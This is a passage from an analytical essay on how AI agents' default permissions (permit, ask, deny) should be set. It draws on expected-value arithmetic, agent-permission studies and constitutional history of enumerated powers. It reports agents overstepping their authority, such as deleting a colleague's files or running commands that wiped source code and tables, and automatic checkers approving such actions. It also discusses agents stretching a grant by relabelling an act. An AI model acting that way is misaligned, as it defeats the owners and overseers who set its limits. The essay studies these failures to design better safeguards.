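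A developer's sorting may also suit most users but be wrong for a particular one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule fails both a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and one who never wants to share the details with anyone. Most of the five commercial agents they examined in mid-2026 either interrupted users with frequent requests or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. An owner who wanted to do the sorting personally would have had few good tools for it.

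Another candidate is the maker of the application the agent uses. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which a calendar's maker states which operations count as reading, creating or changing entries, and the user chooses which of these the agent may perform. An agent told to find room for a meeting might delete other appointments to clear a space, but it couldn't do so if it had permission only to read. The maker knows what each operation does but can't know which appointments matter to the user, and has to label every new operation correctly.

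A model can also sort each request as it arrives. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model rates how clear the user's intention is and whether the request carries a risk, such as disclosing private information or doing something irreversible. Changing a screen's brightness is low-risk even if the user didn't intend it. The best reply to the objection is that the owner can write rules about these ratings instead of particular acts, so the rules can apply to acts that didn't exist when the owner wrote them.

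But sorting an act requires knowing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that were exactly what the user had requested. One, meant to deploy a project, also overwrote its source code. The other, meant to update a database, also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both. A checker that first ran each command in an isolated copy and read a short report of the effects blocked both, and the agent then finished the two tasks safely. The trial run added 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per command. Software often allows this kind of rehearsal, but the shop's agent can't rehearse a payment or an email to a stranger, so it still has to predict their effects.

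### Whether the silent case has only moved

Suppose acts are sorted into kinds, and each kind has its own default of permit, ask or deny. A single default for everything is the special case in which all the kinds have the same default. A critic can object that sorting does not settle what an agent may do, because the instructions may not specify which kind an act belongs to. An act that belongs to none of the kinds has no default, so the agent is again without guidance.

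Part of the reply is that the owner can add a closure rule, which is a last kind called "anything else" with its own default. This is still a single default, as the critic may point out, but it covers only the acts that nobody could assign to another kind. If the list of kinds is reasonably good, there will be few such acts, and a strict rule for them should do little harm.

Vague boundaries between kinds of act cause more trouble than missing kinds. A two-year service contract for the freezer, for example, could count as a repair or a long-term debt. More kinds would help, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that coarse sorting blocks safe actions, while very fine sorting becomes a burden to maintain. A simpler remedy is to give any act that might belong to two kinds the stricter of the two defaults.

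Sorting acts by how serious they are also doesn't tell an agent whose property it may touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers of Claude Code and two rival products on operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker approved the agent's attempt to delete a colleague's files.

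Of the 143 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. More capable checkers did not solve the problem, since no model can apply a rule it hasn't been given. When the researchers added a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the task covered, the share of wrongly approved actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent attempted anything outside its authority.

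The high failure rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work because, as *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes, the benchmark that supplied these tasks leaves their scope vague on purpose. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of the right restriction unaided. Even so, the experiment supports the critic on one point, since sorted defaults did not remove the need for a grant that says what the task covers. They work best in addition to such a grant, when they determine how strictly to treat whatever it omits.

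Small acts can also add up to a grave one. One agent might look up customer records, a second might write a letter and a third might send it, and together they disclose something none of them had authority to disclose. Classifying each step separately will miss this, so a limit on disclosure has to cover the whole task, as the shop's shared budget does.

For the shop, four lines would cover most of this:

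- **Go ahead:** anything that keeps the listed goods fit to sell and costs less than £400 altogether.
- **Ask me or my deputy, and wait:** anything that costs more, lasts longer than a month or commits the shop to someone new.
- **Never, unless I have named the act in writing:** share passwords or door codes, borrow money, give away the shop's property or change your own permissions.
- **If you can't tell which line applies:** use the strictest one that might.

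Under these instructions the agent can pay for the repair and a night's cold storage, which together cost £380, but it can't send the door code. The owner set the threshold at £400, so if the engineer quotes £900, the agent has to ask. If neither the owner nor the deputy answers in time, the shop loses £4,000 of food.

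## What makes one default cheaper than another

The shop owner's £400 limit was a guess. Losing £4,000 of food to avoid a £900 repair is a bad trade unless the owner was likely to refuse the repair. We can calculate how likely a refusal would have to be.

### Deny or permit

Suppose an agent is considering an act that its instructions don't cover. Let p be the probability that the principal would want the act. Compared with doing nothing, the act gains V if it is wanted and loses L if it is not.

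- Denying yields 0.
- Permitting yields pV − (1 − p)L on average.

Permitting is therefore better when p is greater than L/(V + L). V includes any harm that inaction would cause, so denial is scored as zero even when it does harm.

For the original £300 repair, V is £3,700 and L is £300, so the threshold is 7.5%, as before. If the repair costs £900, V falls to £3,100, L rises to £900, and the threshold becomes 22.5%. Refusing £900 repairs whenever the owner can't be reached makes sense only if the owner would want fewer than 22.5% of them.

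Now suppose the shop owes a supplier £20,000 for new shelving. The agent has authority to pay the bill, but someone emails to request that it change the supplier's bank details first, and its instructions don't mention changing bank details. If the email is genuine, making the change at once saves perhaps £100 in late fees and phone calls. If it is a fraud, the shop loses £20,000. The threshold is 20,000/20,100, or 99.5%.

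Booking the repair gains £100 on average even if the owner would want only one such repair in ten, but changing the bank details loses £101 on average even if 99 requests in 100 are genuine. Defenders of default-deny and default-permit probably disagree partly because they use different examples. Security agencies write about deleted logs, where V is small and L is large, while Locke wrote about a fire.

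Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities from the benefits and risks of a treatment and the reliability and risks of a test. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. For an agent, asking the principal corresponds to testing.

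### When asking is worth the trouble

Let c be the cost of asking, including the interruption and the delay. Let g be the chance that whoever answers approves a wanted act, and h the chance that they approve an unwanted one. Asking then yields pgV − (1 − p)hL − c. Comparing this with the other two choices gives two conditions:

- Asking beats denying when p > (c + hL)/(gV + hL).
- Asking beats permitting when p < ((1 − h)L − c)/((1 − h)L + (1 − g)V).

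The table assumes that asking costs £5 and that the answerer approves 95% of wanted acts. These values and the two values of h are only illustrations, since h has to come from studies of real people.

| | £300 freezer repair | New bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Permit above, if asking is impossible | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Ask between, if h is 10% | 1% and 58% | 95.7% and 99.94% |
| Ask between, if h is 1% | 0.2% and 61% | 69.5% and 99.95% |

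In the bank case, whether asking is worthwhile depends almost entirely on h. If nine requests in ten are genuine and the answerer approves 10% of the frauds, asking loses about £120 per request and the agent should refuse, but if the answerer approves only 1% of them, asking gains about £60.

Whom an agent asks can matter more than whether it asks. An owner who reads the bank email can tell little more from it than the agent can, but the supplier, reached on the phone number from an old invoice, knows the answer. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact because they call for different fixes. The agent needs the owner's permission for the £900 repair, but to deal with the bank email it needs a fact that the supplier has.

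For the freezer, the upper threshold is low because an owner who is asked can also mistakenly refuse a repair they would really want. If a busy owner refuses 5% of such repairs, they lose an average of £185 per wanted repair. If the owner never made that mistake, asking would be worthwhile up to a threshold of 98%.

The formula treats an unanswered request as a refusal. While the owner is on a flight, g and h are both zero, so asking costs £5 and achieves nothing. Default-ask therefore needs a second default for when nobody replies, and the same threshold, L/(V + L), applies to it. If there is still no reply when the food is about to spoil, the agent should usually book the repair, but it should leave the bank details unchanged however long the supplier takes to reply.

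An agent can also look for the answer before it interrupts anyone. In the mathematical model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to search until a set number of searches have failed, and then ask. That number rises with the fee for asking. In one example, the agent asks at once when the fee is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The shop's agent might check the freezer's temperature sensor, if there is one, before messaging anyone.

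### Who does the arithmetic

The owner has to choose a default before anything goes wrong, so the p used to choose it is an average over many possible cases. An agent that has read the actual email may be able to estimate p for that case. Interpreting authority by its purpose relies on such estimates. Setting defaults by kind of act instead gives each kind its own threshold.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) combines the two. The agent may act only if the probability that it has authority reaches a threshold, which never falls as the act becomes more severe. The threshold depends on severity alone, so the agent would need the same confidence for a £300 repair whether it saved £4,000 of food or £310. This rule wastes some good opportunities, but it also prevents an agent from justifying a drastic act by overestimating its benefits.

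Letting the agent apply the full formula would be riskier, because a large enough V would favour breaking almost any rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares staying silent, asking, assisting and acting by their expected utility, but holds that authorisation cannot be "only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset". That seems right. A principal can use the formula to choose a rule, but the agent's authority then comes from that rule.

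The same framework's "assist" option is a useful middle course, in which the agent offers a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. The shop's agent could fill in the engineer's booking form and leave the deputy to submit it.

Even careful people disagree about what an agent should do, so p is only approximate. Three computer-science students independently labelled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, and their agreement on whether the agent should simply act was 0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the students were outsiders, and the person whose files were at stake might have been more certain.

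### Permanent losses and repeated mistakes

If someone can undo part of the damage, L is smaller. If the bank can recover 80% of a misdirected payment, L falls from £20,000 to £4,000, but the threshold falls only from 99.5% to 97.6% because the act's potential benefit is still small compared with the loss. The bank would have to recover all but £100 to bring the threshold down to 50%.

The better default also depends on whether the agent can wait. If the owner lands at noon and the food will keep until two, the agent can let the owner decide. Waiting keeps the full gain from a wanted repair and avoids the loss from an unwanted one, so it is better than acting at once whatever p is, provided the owner judges correctly and the delay does no harm. The 7.5% threshold applies only when the chance to act is about to disappear.

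Averages also mislead when one mistake can end the business. An act with a 0.1% chance of bankrupting the shop may look worthwhile if it usually earns enough. If the agent does it 1,000 times, the shop has only a 37% chance of surviving. A principal should cap the total risk over the whole period rather than judge each act separately.

Copies of an agent raise a different problem because they can all make the same mistake. If 10,000 shops use one model and each has a 0.5% chance of losing £20,000 this year, the expected total loss is £1 million, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, about 50 shops will lose money, and an insurer can plan for that. If every copy fails together, there is a 99.5% chance of no loss and a 0.5% chance of a £200 million loss.

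An owner who looks only at their own shop sees the same odds in both cases. Insurers, banks and the developer bear the difference, so they have reason to want a stricter default than the owner would choose. Fraudsters make the problem worse, because an email that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so p falls everywhere at once. Identical refusals can also do damage, for instance if thousands of agents decline to book repairs during a heatwave. But a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy with one update.

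### Defaults that make someone speak

When a contract is silent, the law usually supplies a majoritarian default, the term that most parties would have chosen, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argued that the law should sometimes set a penalty default instead. One party would dislike this default, so a party with useful information has to reveal it to get a better term.

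The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, reasoning that nobody had told the carrier why delay would be so costly. Under this rule, a customer with unusually high stakes has a reason to mention them beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

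A majoritarian default for AI agents would permit whatever most principals want. By the formula above, this is the right test only when V equals L. Most supplier requests to change bank details may be genuine, but honouring them all by default would be disastrous.

Default-deny and default-permit both press the principal, here the freezer's owner, to state their wishes. That makes sense because only the owner knows whether they planned to scrap the freezer on Friday. But the agent knows that the freezer has failed and the owner doesn't, and default-ask requires the agent to tell them. The developer knows the most about how the agent tends to behave when its instructions run out, but none of these defaults makes the developer disclose it. A rule that made developers bear losses from undisclosed tendencies would do so.

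A penalty default also works only on people who know about it in time. An owner who learns about default-deny only after the freezer has thawed had no chance to avoid the penalty. A better design would be a setup screen that requires the owner to choose a default, including one for unanswered messages, before the agent starts.

### Why a principal might forbid good options

So far we have treated an unwanted act as a mistake about what the principal wants. An agent may also have preferences of its own, such as favoring the option most likely to finish the task. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied a principal who decides which projects an agent may choose. The principal can check the chosen project but can't see which others were available.

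In their 2008 working version, Armstrong and Vickers proved that permitting every project that leaves the principal better off is too generous whenever the agent sometimes has a choice of projects. The principal loses almost nothing by banning a project that is barely worth having, and the ban may lead the agent to choose a much better one.

Suppose the shop's agent can replace the freezer for £900 or, if an engineer is available, repair it for £300. Either saves the stock, but the agent always prefers replacement because new freezers rarely fail. If we ignore the new freezer's resale value, banning replacement saves the shop £600 when an engineer is available and loses it £3,100 when none is. The ban is worthwhile if engineers are available more than 84% of the time.

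Armstrong and Vickers also worked out how strict the rule should be. In one example, a project's value ranges from −1 to 1 for the principal and from 0 to 1 for the agent, all values are equally likely, and the principal cares only about their own payoff. If the agent has μ projects on average, the principal should permit a project worth u to the agent only if it is worth at least μu/(4 + μu) to the principal. For the projects the agent likes most (u = 1), that minimum is 0.33 when the agent has two projects on average and 0.93 when it has fifty.

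More capable agents find more options, so this result supports giving them less discretion, unless their preferences are also closer to the principal's. In another of the paper's examples, the principal permits more when the projects the agent likes tend to be good for the principal too.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The principal must be able to verify what a project is worth, know roughly how the agent's preferences differ, and stick to the ban. If the agent reports that it has no permitted option, the principal will be tempted to relent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that classic delegation models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. A shop owner can't look up how much the agent prefers new freezers, so the direction of the result is more useful than its numbers. When finding projects takes effort, the principal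 may even do best to permit some bad ones as encouragement, but it isn't clear that AI agents need this encouragement.

Asking for permission can recover some of the value lost to a ban. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) compares agents that may propose only one project with agents that may propose several. It measures the principal's worst-case regret, roughly the most the principal could lose by not knowing which projects were available. Regret was lower with several proposals, partly because the principal could fall back on something better than rejection. An agent that asks about a £900 freezer should therefore also mention the alternatives of the repair and a night's cold storage.

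### Guarantees for agents that can ask

The formula needs values for V and L, which nobody can supply for a danger nobody has imagined. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent for that situation. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. Before acting, it selects enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It can also let a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when the mentor might achieve much more than it would.

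"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody has described the event in advance. For any such event, one possible model matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps that model in its set and judges each plan by its worst case, so any plan that causes the event scores zero. If every plan scores zero, the agent defers to the mentor.

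This is close to default-ask for anything unprecedented. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so an agent that had never seen anyone book an engineer might leave the first booking to the owner. Letting the stock spoil might also be unprecedented, and then the agent would have no acceptable plan and would hand over the decision. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

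The guarantee holds only if the true world is among the agent's models and the mentor can be trusted not to cause the disaster. The results about performance and asking the mentor hold only in the limit. No computer could run the agent in a complex world, so the work shows only that caution about unknown dangers is possible in principle.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent must ask to achieve such safety. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, and its score is the probability of getting through every step without an irreparable mistake. They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many unrelated groups that the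 agent can't ask about most of them and must guess.

The agent can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. It can then mostly follow what it has learned and ask when a situation looks unlike any it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues proved that, over time, the share of steps on which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall to zero very slowly. The upper limit on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million steps if one feature is enough, but about 720,000 if the agent needs ten. A real agent might ask far fewer, but the limit doesn't guarantee that questions to the owner would soon become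 rare.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This is probably true of ordinary stock orders but may not be true when there is fraud, because a fraudster tries to make a false email look like the real ones the owner has approved. The proof further assumes that the agent knows the general type of rule the mentor follows.

Both guarantees measure the agent against a mentor who answers whenever asked. They don't cover an agent whose owner is on a flight and can't be reached, and an agent that learns to match a mentor who approves one fraud in ten will not be safe.

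### Four questions for the evidence

The cheapest default depends partly on four facts about people and machines that arithmetic can't supply. Denial yields zero only if agents stop where their written permissions end. Estimates of p are useful only if agents judge well which acts their principals have authorised or would want. The case for asking depends on c, g and h, and therefore on whether people answer well when an agent refers a decision to them. L depends on whether anyone can repair the loss afterwards or make someone else pay for it.

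## Whether written lists of powers hold

Default-deny protects a principal only if the delegate stays within the list of powers. Governments and companies have worked from such lists for more than two centuries, and many have gone beyond them. They usually argued that a listed power covered what they wanted to do, and courts often agreed.

### A bank that nobody had listed

The main list of Congress's powers in the US Constitution has eighteen entries. The last, the Necessary and Proper Clause, lets Congress make the laws it needs to carry out the others. It works much like a human agent's implied authority, except that the drafters wrote it into the grant. Edmund Randolph helped draft the Constitution but refused to sign it. *The Sum of All Delegated Power* (Lash, 2014) recounts his fear that a mistaken reading of the clause would allow federal power "to gather to a dangerous length".

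The clause became important in 1791, when Congress considered a bill to create a national bank, although no entry on the list mentioned banking or creating corporations. Madison told the House of Representatives that limited, listed powers were the "essential characteristic" of the new government, and that the bank was therefore unconstitutional. The House passed the bill by 39 votes to 20 (Coan and Schwartz, 2024, *The Original Meaning of Enumerated Powers*).

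The Supreme Court ruled on the question in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), after Maryland taxed a branch of the second national bank and the branch's cashier refused to pay. Chief Justice Marshall conceded that the Constitution does not mention a bank, but he reasoned that a bank is a useful means of exercising powers it does list, including collecting taxes, borrowing money, regulating commerce and supporting armies. He held that "necessary" in the Necessary and Proper Clause did not mean indispensable. If the purpose falls within a listed power, Congress may choose any appropriate means that the Constitution does not prohibit. He also pointed out that the Articles of Confederation had reserved to the states every power not "expressly" delegated, and that the drafters of the Tenth Amendment had left that word out.

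The same reasoning would let the shop's agent book the freezer engineer, and probably rent a van or hire a driver to collect an order. A list of purposes that implies the means to achieve them therefore gives a delegate far more authority than a list of acts, even if the two lists are equally short.

Coan and Schwartz identify three periods in which the Supreme Court strictly enforced the list of Congress's powers: 1837 to 1861, the mid-1890s to the First World War, and 1933 to 1937. These total just over fifty of about 230 years. At other times the Court read the entries broadly or recognised powers that appear on no list, such as control over immigration. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against child labour, holding that the law exceeded Congress's power over commerce among the states. In 1941 it overruled that decision and upheld federal rules on wages and hours, although nobody had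 amended the commerce entry in between. Congress later relied on the same power for the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The two critics who give this account want the Court to renounce strict enumeration, and they accept that their own values may have influenced their history. Counting the years in which judges were strict also leaves out politicians who restrained themselves. Schwartz (2017) notes in *A Question Perpetually Arising* that Presidents Madison and Monroe both vetoed bills for roads and canals on constitutional grounds. Nobody can count the bills that members of Congress never introduced because they thought them unconstitutional.

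The list of Congress's powers held for generations on the subject of slavery. Before the Civil War, there was a broad consensus that Congress had no power over slavery within the states, and Schwartz argues that protecting slavery was the main reason for the doctrine of enumerated powers. The list seems to have held there because powerful people wanted it to, and they would have resisted a broader reading whatever the text said.

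The limits still have some effect. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with commerce. Congress passed the ban again, limited to guns with some connection to interstate commerce, which nearly all guns have. In 2012 a majority of the justices said that the commerce power could not support a requirement to buy health insurance, but the Court treated the penalty for not buying it as a tax and upheld it. In both cases Congress got most of what it wanted by relying on different wording or a different entry. An agent that explains its actions by citing entries in its grant could also get most of what it wants by changing the wording or citing another entry.

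Strict reading can also leave gaps. Schwartz points out that if the national list must always leave something out, Congress may lack the power to deal with some problems that no single state can handle in practice. Franklin Roosevelt called this a "No Man's Land of final futility". Schwartz thinks judges stretched the list mainly to avoid such gaps. The shop's agent is in roughly the same position when the freezer fails and the owner is on a plane.

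### Whether a list must leave something out

The constitutional scholar Richard Primus argues that even if Congress's listed powers now reach almost everything, they have not necessarily been misread. *The Limits of Enumeration* (2014) accepts that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, but rejects the further claim that those powers must add up to less than a general power to legislate. Similarly, permission to have chocolate, vanilla or strawberry ice cream sounds narrower than permission to have ice cream, but the two allow the same choices if the freezer holds no other flavors.

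The shop owner's permission to pay invoices under £500 can widen in the same way. If every business the agent deals with will send an invoice on request, the permission comes close to a general power to spend in amounts under £500.

Primus also distinguishes three kinds of limit. An internal limit comes from the definition of a power, so the power to govern the District of Columbia can support a fire code for the District but not for Delaware. An external limit is a separate prohibition, such as the ban on racial discrimination in voting. A process limit, such as the requirement that two chambers pass the same bill, makes action harder without ruling out any particular result. Primus argues that external and process limits restrain the modern Congress, while internal limits restrain it very little.

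A shop owner can use all three kinds of limit. "Reorder the listed goods" sets an internal limit, "do not borrow" an external one, and "get my deputy's approval before spending more than £200" a process limit. An owner who only lists powers is relying on internal limits, which have worked least well of the three in the United States.

In his published reply to Primus, Lash agrees with him about lists in general but not about the Constitution's list of powers. People often infer that a list is meant to exclude whatever it leaves out. If Alice tells Ben that he and Charlie may eat the leftover casserole, the broccoli and the cheese squares, Ben will understand that they may not eat anything else in the fridge. Lash argues that Americans read the Constitution this way because each state already had a constitution that granted general power, so a document that listed powers stood out. Wilson's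 speech drew attention to the contrast. Lash adds that the Tenth Amendment reserves "the powers not delegated", without the words "if any", which suggests that some powers were left over.

Coan and Schwartz doubt that the original readers agreed on this. They separate three claims that people often treat as one: that Congress has only the listed powers, that every listed power is specific, and that the powers must not add up to a general one. They argue that none of these appears in the text, and that the usual textual arguments for them are circular. Many opponents of the Constitution read it as granting general power, which was one reason they opposed it. Lash would answer that these critics accepted the principle of limited powers and only wanted it written down. Both sides can quote the founding debates at length, but it's hard to separate what people thought the text meant from what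 they hoped or feared it would come to mean.

Most readers of a shop owner's short list would probably draw Ben's inference, but readers of the Constitution disagreed about a text that thirteen states had debated line by line. Whichever side was right, a principal can remove that doubt by writing a closure rule. The rule doesn't narrow the entries, though, so an agent can still read the permission to pay invoices more broadly.

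### Radio under three constitutions

Broadcasting allows an unusual comparison, because three federations had to fit the same invention into constitutions whose drafters had not foreseen it.

The US Constitution let Congress establish post offices and regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court held in 1877 that these powers covered the telegraph because they "keep pace with the progress of the country". With radio, the first gap appeared in a statute rather than in the Constitution. A 1912 statute told the secretary of commerce to license radio stations, but in 1926 a federal court held that it gave the secretary no power to control which frequencies they used. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, using whatever frequencies they liked, according to the Supreme Court's account in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Congress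 then passed a new statute, and in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933) the Supreme Court upheld national regulation of radio under the commerce power, observing that "no state lines divide the radio waves".

Quebec argued that a radio set was property and that the provinces had power over property. Canada's Supreme Court rejected this argument by three votes to two. Justice Smith reasoned that radio appeared on neither the national nor the provincial list, so it fell to the national parliament, which holds the residual power. He added that no province could manage radio alone, because a transmitter as weak as a house lamp could disturb reception 600 miles away.

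Quebec appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court. Its judgment of February 1932, reprinted in *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988), gave two grounds. First, Canada had signed an international radio convention in its own right, something nobody had imagined in 1867, so the residual clause gave parliament the power to carry out the convention. Second, the judges found that broadcasting was already on the list, under "telegraphs" and under "undertakings" that connect the provinces. For this they consulted the *Oxford Dictionary*, which defined a telegraph as an apparatus for sending messages to a distance.

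The Australian case began in September 1934, when inspectors found an unlicensed radio in Dulcie Williams's home in Sydney. A magistrate fined her £1. Australia's constitution lets the national parliament make laws about "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), the High Court of Australia upheld the conviction by five votes to one. Two of the judges had little doubt that the constitution's drafters had chosen these words because they knew of the American dispute over the telegraph and wanted to cover inventions nobody had thought of yet.

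| | Holder of unlisted powers | Main grounds for national control of radio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | States | Listed power over interstate commerce |
| Canada | National parliament | Residual clause, and listed "telegraphs" and "undertakings" |
| Australia | States | Listed "telephonic" and "other like services" |

All three national governments won, whichever default their constitution used. The practical case for national control was strong, and the judges found words to support it. But the three decisions were not independent. Every judge in the Australian majority relied on the Canadian decision, and both courts drew on an English case of 1880 or on later cases that applied its reasoning. The Australian states also put up little resistance. Justice Dixon, dissenting, said that nobody had raised the question in their interests and that they were apparently "well content" with national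 control.

The Australian judges agreed that "other like services" covered future inventions but not on what "like" meant. Chief Justice Latham looked at function, and thought broadcasting was like the post because both were communication services. Justice Starke looked at the means of providing the service, such as electrical transmission. Latham rejected that test because the post office also used horses, and nobody thought parliament's power over the post extended to horses. Justice Dixon looked at what the public could do with the service. The post, the telegraph and the telephone all let one person send a message to another, whereas a radio audience can only listen.

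An owner who tells an agent to reorder stock "and do similar tasks" invites the same disagreement. Booking an engineer is similar if the point is to keep the shelves full, but not if the point is to buy goods from a known supplier. The owner can prevent this by saying how a task must be similar.

An earlier chief justice, Samuel Griffith, had suggested a sensible limit on this kind of growth in 1908. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number 1453*, Griffith said that a listed power extends to new developments "now unthought of" as long as they concern the same subject. But parliament cannot enlarge its powers by giving a subject outside them the name of one inside. This test can be hard to apply, as *Brislan* showed, but it does identify relabelling as the trick to look for.

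Canada's residual clause gave the national parliament less power than one might expect. The Supreme Court of Canada (1936) held that the clause did not let parliament regulate individual trades that were partly local, such as the marketing of farm products. In 1937 the Privy Council held that signing a treaty did not give parliament power over provincial subjects either, which weakened one of the two grounds for the radio decision. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca (2022) told a Canadian committee that national control of broadcasting rested on the listed "undertakings".

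Meanwhile, the US Supreme Court was widening one of Congress's listed powers. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), it let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew to feed the farm's own animals. So within a few years, Congress could regulate wheat that never left the farm, while the government with general authority couldn't regulate much of the ordinary trade in farm produce. The breadth of the listed powers and the sympathies of the judges mattered more than the default rule for unlisted powers.

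### Wales changes its default

Wales allows a closer comparison because the same legislature worked under both defaults. *Supreme Court Ruling on Welsh Legislation* (Sherlock, 2014) explains that from 2011 the Welsh Assembly could pass laws only on listed subjects, whereas the legislatures of Scotland and Northern Ireland could pass laws on anything not reserved to the UK Parliament. Lawyers call these the conferred-powers and reserved-powers models.

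The Welsh list soon led to litigation. The Assembly's first bill under the new powers removed some functions from a UK minister, which the rules generally forbade. The UK Supreme Court allowed the bill because the rules made an exception for changes incidental to something the Assembly could do.

The next dispute was over farm wages. In June 2013 the UK government abolished the board that set minimum wages for agricultural workers in England and Wales. Two weeks later the Welsh government introduced a bill to keep the system in Wales, and the UK's attorney general referred it to the Supreme Court (Seaton 2014, *The Agricultural Sector in Wales*). The Assembly's list of powers included agriculture, but the attorney general said the bill was really about employment, which neither the list nor its exceptions mentioned. Lawyers called such topics "silent subjects".

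The court ruled unanimously for the Assembly in *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill* (Reed and Thomas, 2014), holding that agriculture meant the whole industry, including the people who work in it. A law that fairly related to a listed subject was valid even if it also related to an unmentioned one. The ruling therefore gave the Assembly some power over employment, as long as it could connect each law to a listed subject.

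Both the Assembly and the UK government had reasons to want a change. The Assembly's presiding officer complained that three of its bills had gone to the Supreme Court in two years (Butler, 2014, *Statement by the National Assembly's Presiding Officer, Dame Rosemary Butler AM*). The Assembly won the first two cases and lost the third, in 2015. The UK government had discovered that leaving a subject unmentioned did not stop the Assembly from legislating on it. The Wales Act 2017 gave the Assembly power over everything except a list of about 200 reserved matters. Employment was on the list, with an exception for agricultural wages.

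The Act also reversed the rule for laws that relate to more than one subject. Under the old rules, a law on farm wages was valid because it related to agriculture, even though it also related to employment. Now a law is invalid if it relates to a reserved matter, even if it also relates to something the Assembly controls. A change from default-deny to default-permit can therefore reduce a delegate's authority in some areas. In 2017, the Welsh government hurried to introduce a bill on minimum alcohol prices before the new rules took effect, because those rules reserved the sale and supply of alcohol.

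In the first five years after the change, the UK's law officers did not refer any bill passed under the new rules to the Supreme Court. The new model may be part of the reason, but the Scottish Parliament has had a reserved-powers model since 1999 and still lost in the Supreme Court, at least in part, in 2018, 2021 and 2022. Those cases concerned Brexit, children's rights and an independence referendum, on which the Scottish and UK governments strongly disagreed. Litigation probably depends more on how far governments disagree than on which of them holds the unlisted powers.

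When a shop owner's permissions and bans for an agent conflict, which one prevails may affect the agent's authority as much as the default for actions that neither covers.

### A clause for unlisted powers in the European Union

The European Union has only the powers that its member states confer on it in the treaties, and every other power stays with them. But Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets their governments adopt a suitable measure if the EU needs to act to achieve one of the treaties' objectives and the treaties have not given it the necessary powers. The European Commission must propose the measure, the European Parliament must consent, and every government must agree. In 1979 the governments used an earlier version of this clause to protect wild birds, although the treaty did not then mention the environment.

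This clause is the closest constitutional equivalent of default-ask. A central institution that lacks a power can request it for a particular measure, and the members who would be giving it up decide. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice held that the clause could not authorise the EU's predecessor to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would have changed the constitutional system itself and so required a new treaty. Under a comparable rule for AI agents, a one-off approval could authorise a repair but couldn't change how the agent's permissions work.

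Some EU members have made approval harder still. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not vote for a measure under Article 352 until parliament had passed a law authorising it. However urgent the problem, a proposal has no effect until it is approved, and a single country can block it.

When permission is hard to get, delegates look for a listed power that lets them act without it. EU institutions can often act without unanimity if they present a measure as part of building the internal market. They tried this with a broad ban on tobacco advertising, which would have covered posters and ashtrays as well as magazines. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the ban because the power to improve the internal market was not a general power to regulate it. An owner who makes an agent wait for three people's approval gives it a similar incentive to decide that "maintain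 equipment" already covers a new purchase. A quick answer from one deputy would reduce that incentive, but it would protect the owner less than careful review by three people.

### Company lists that limited almost nothing

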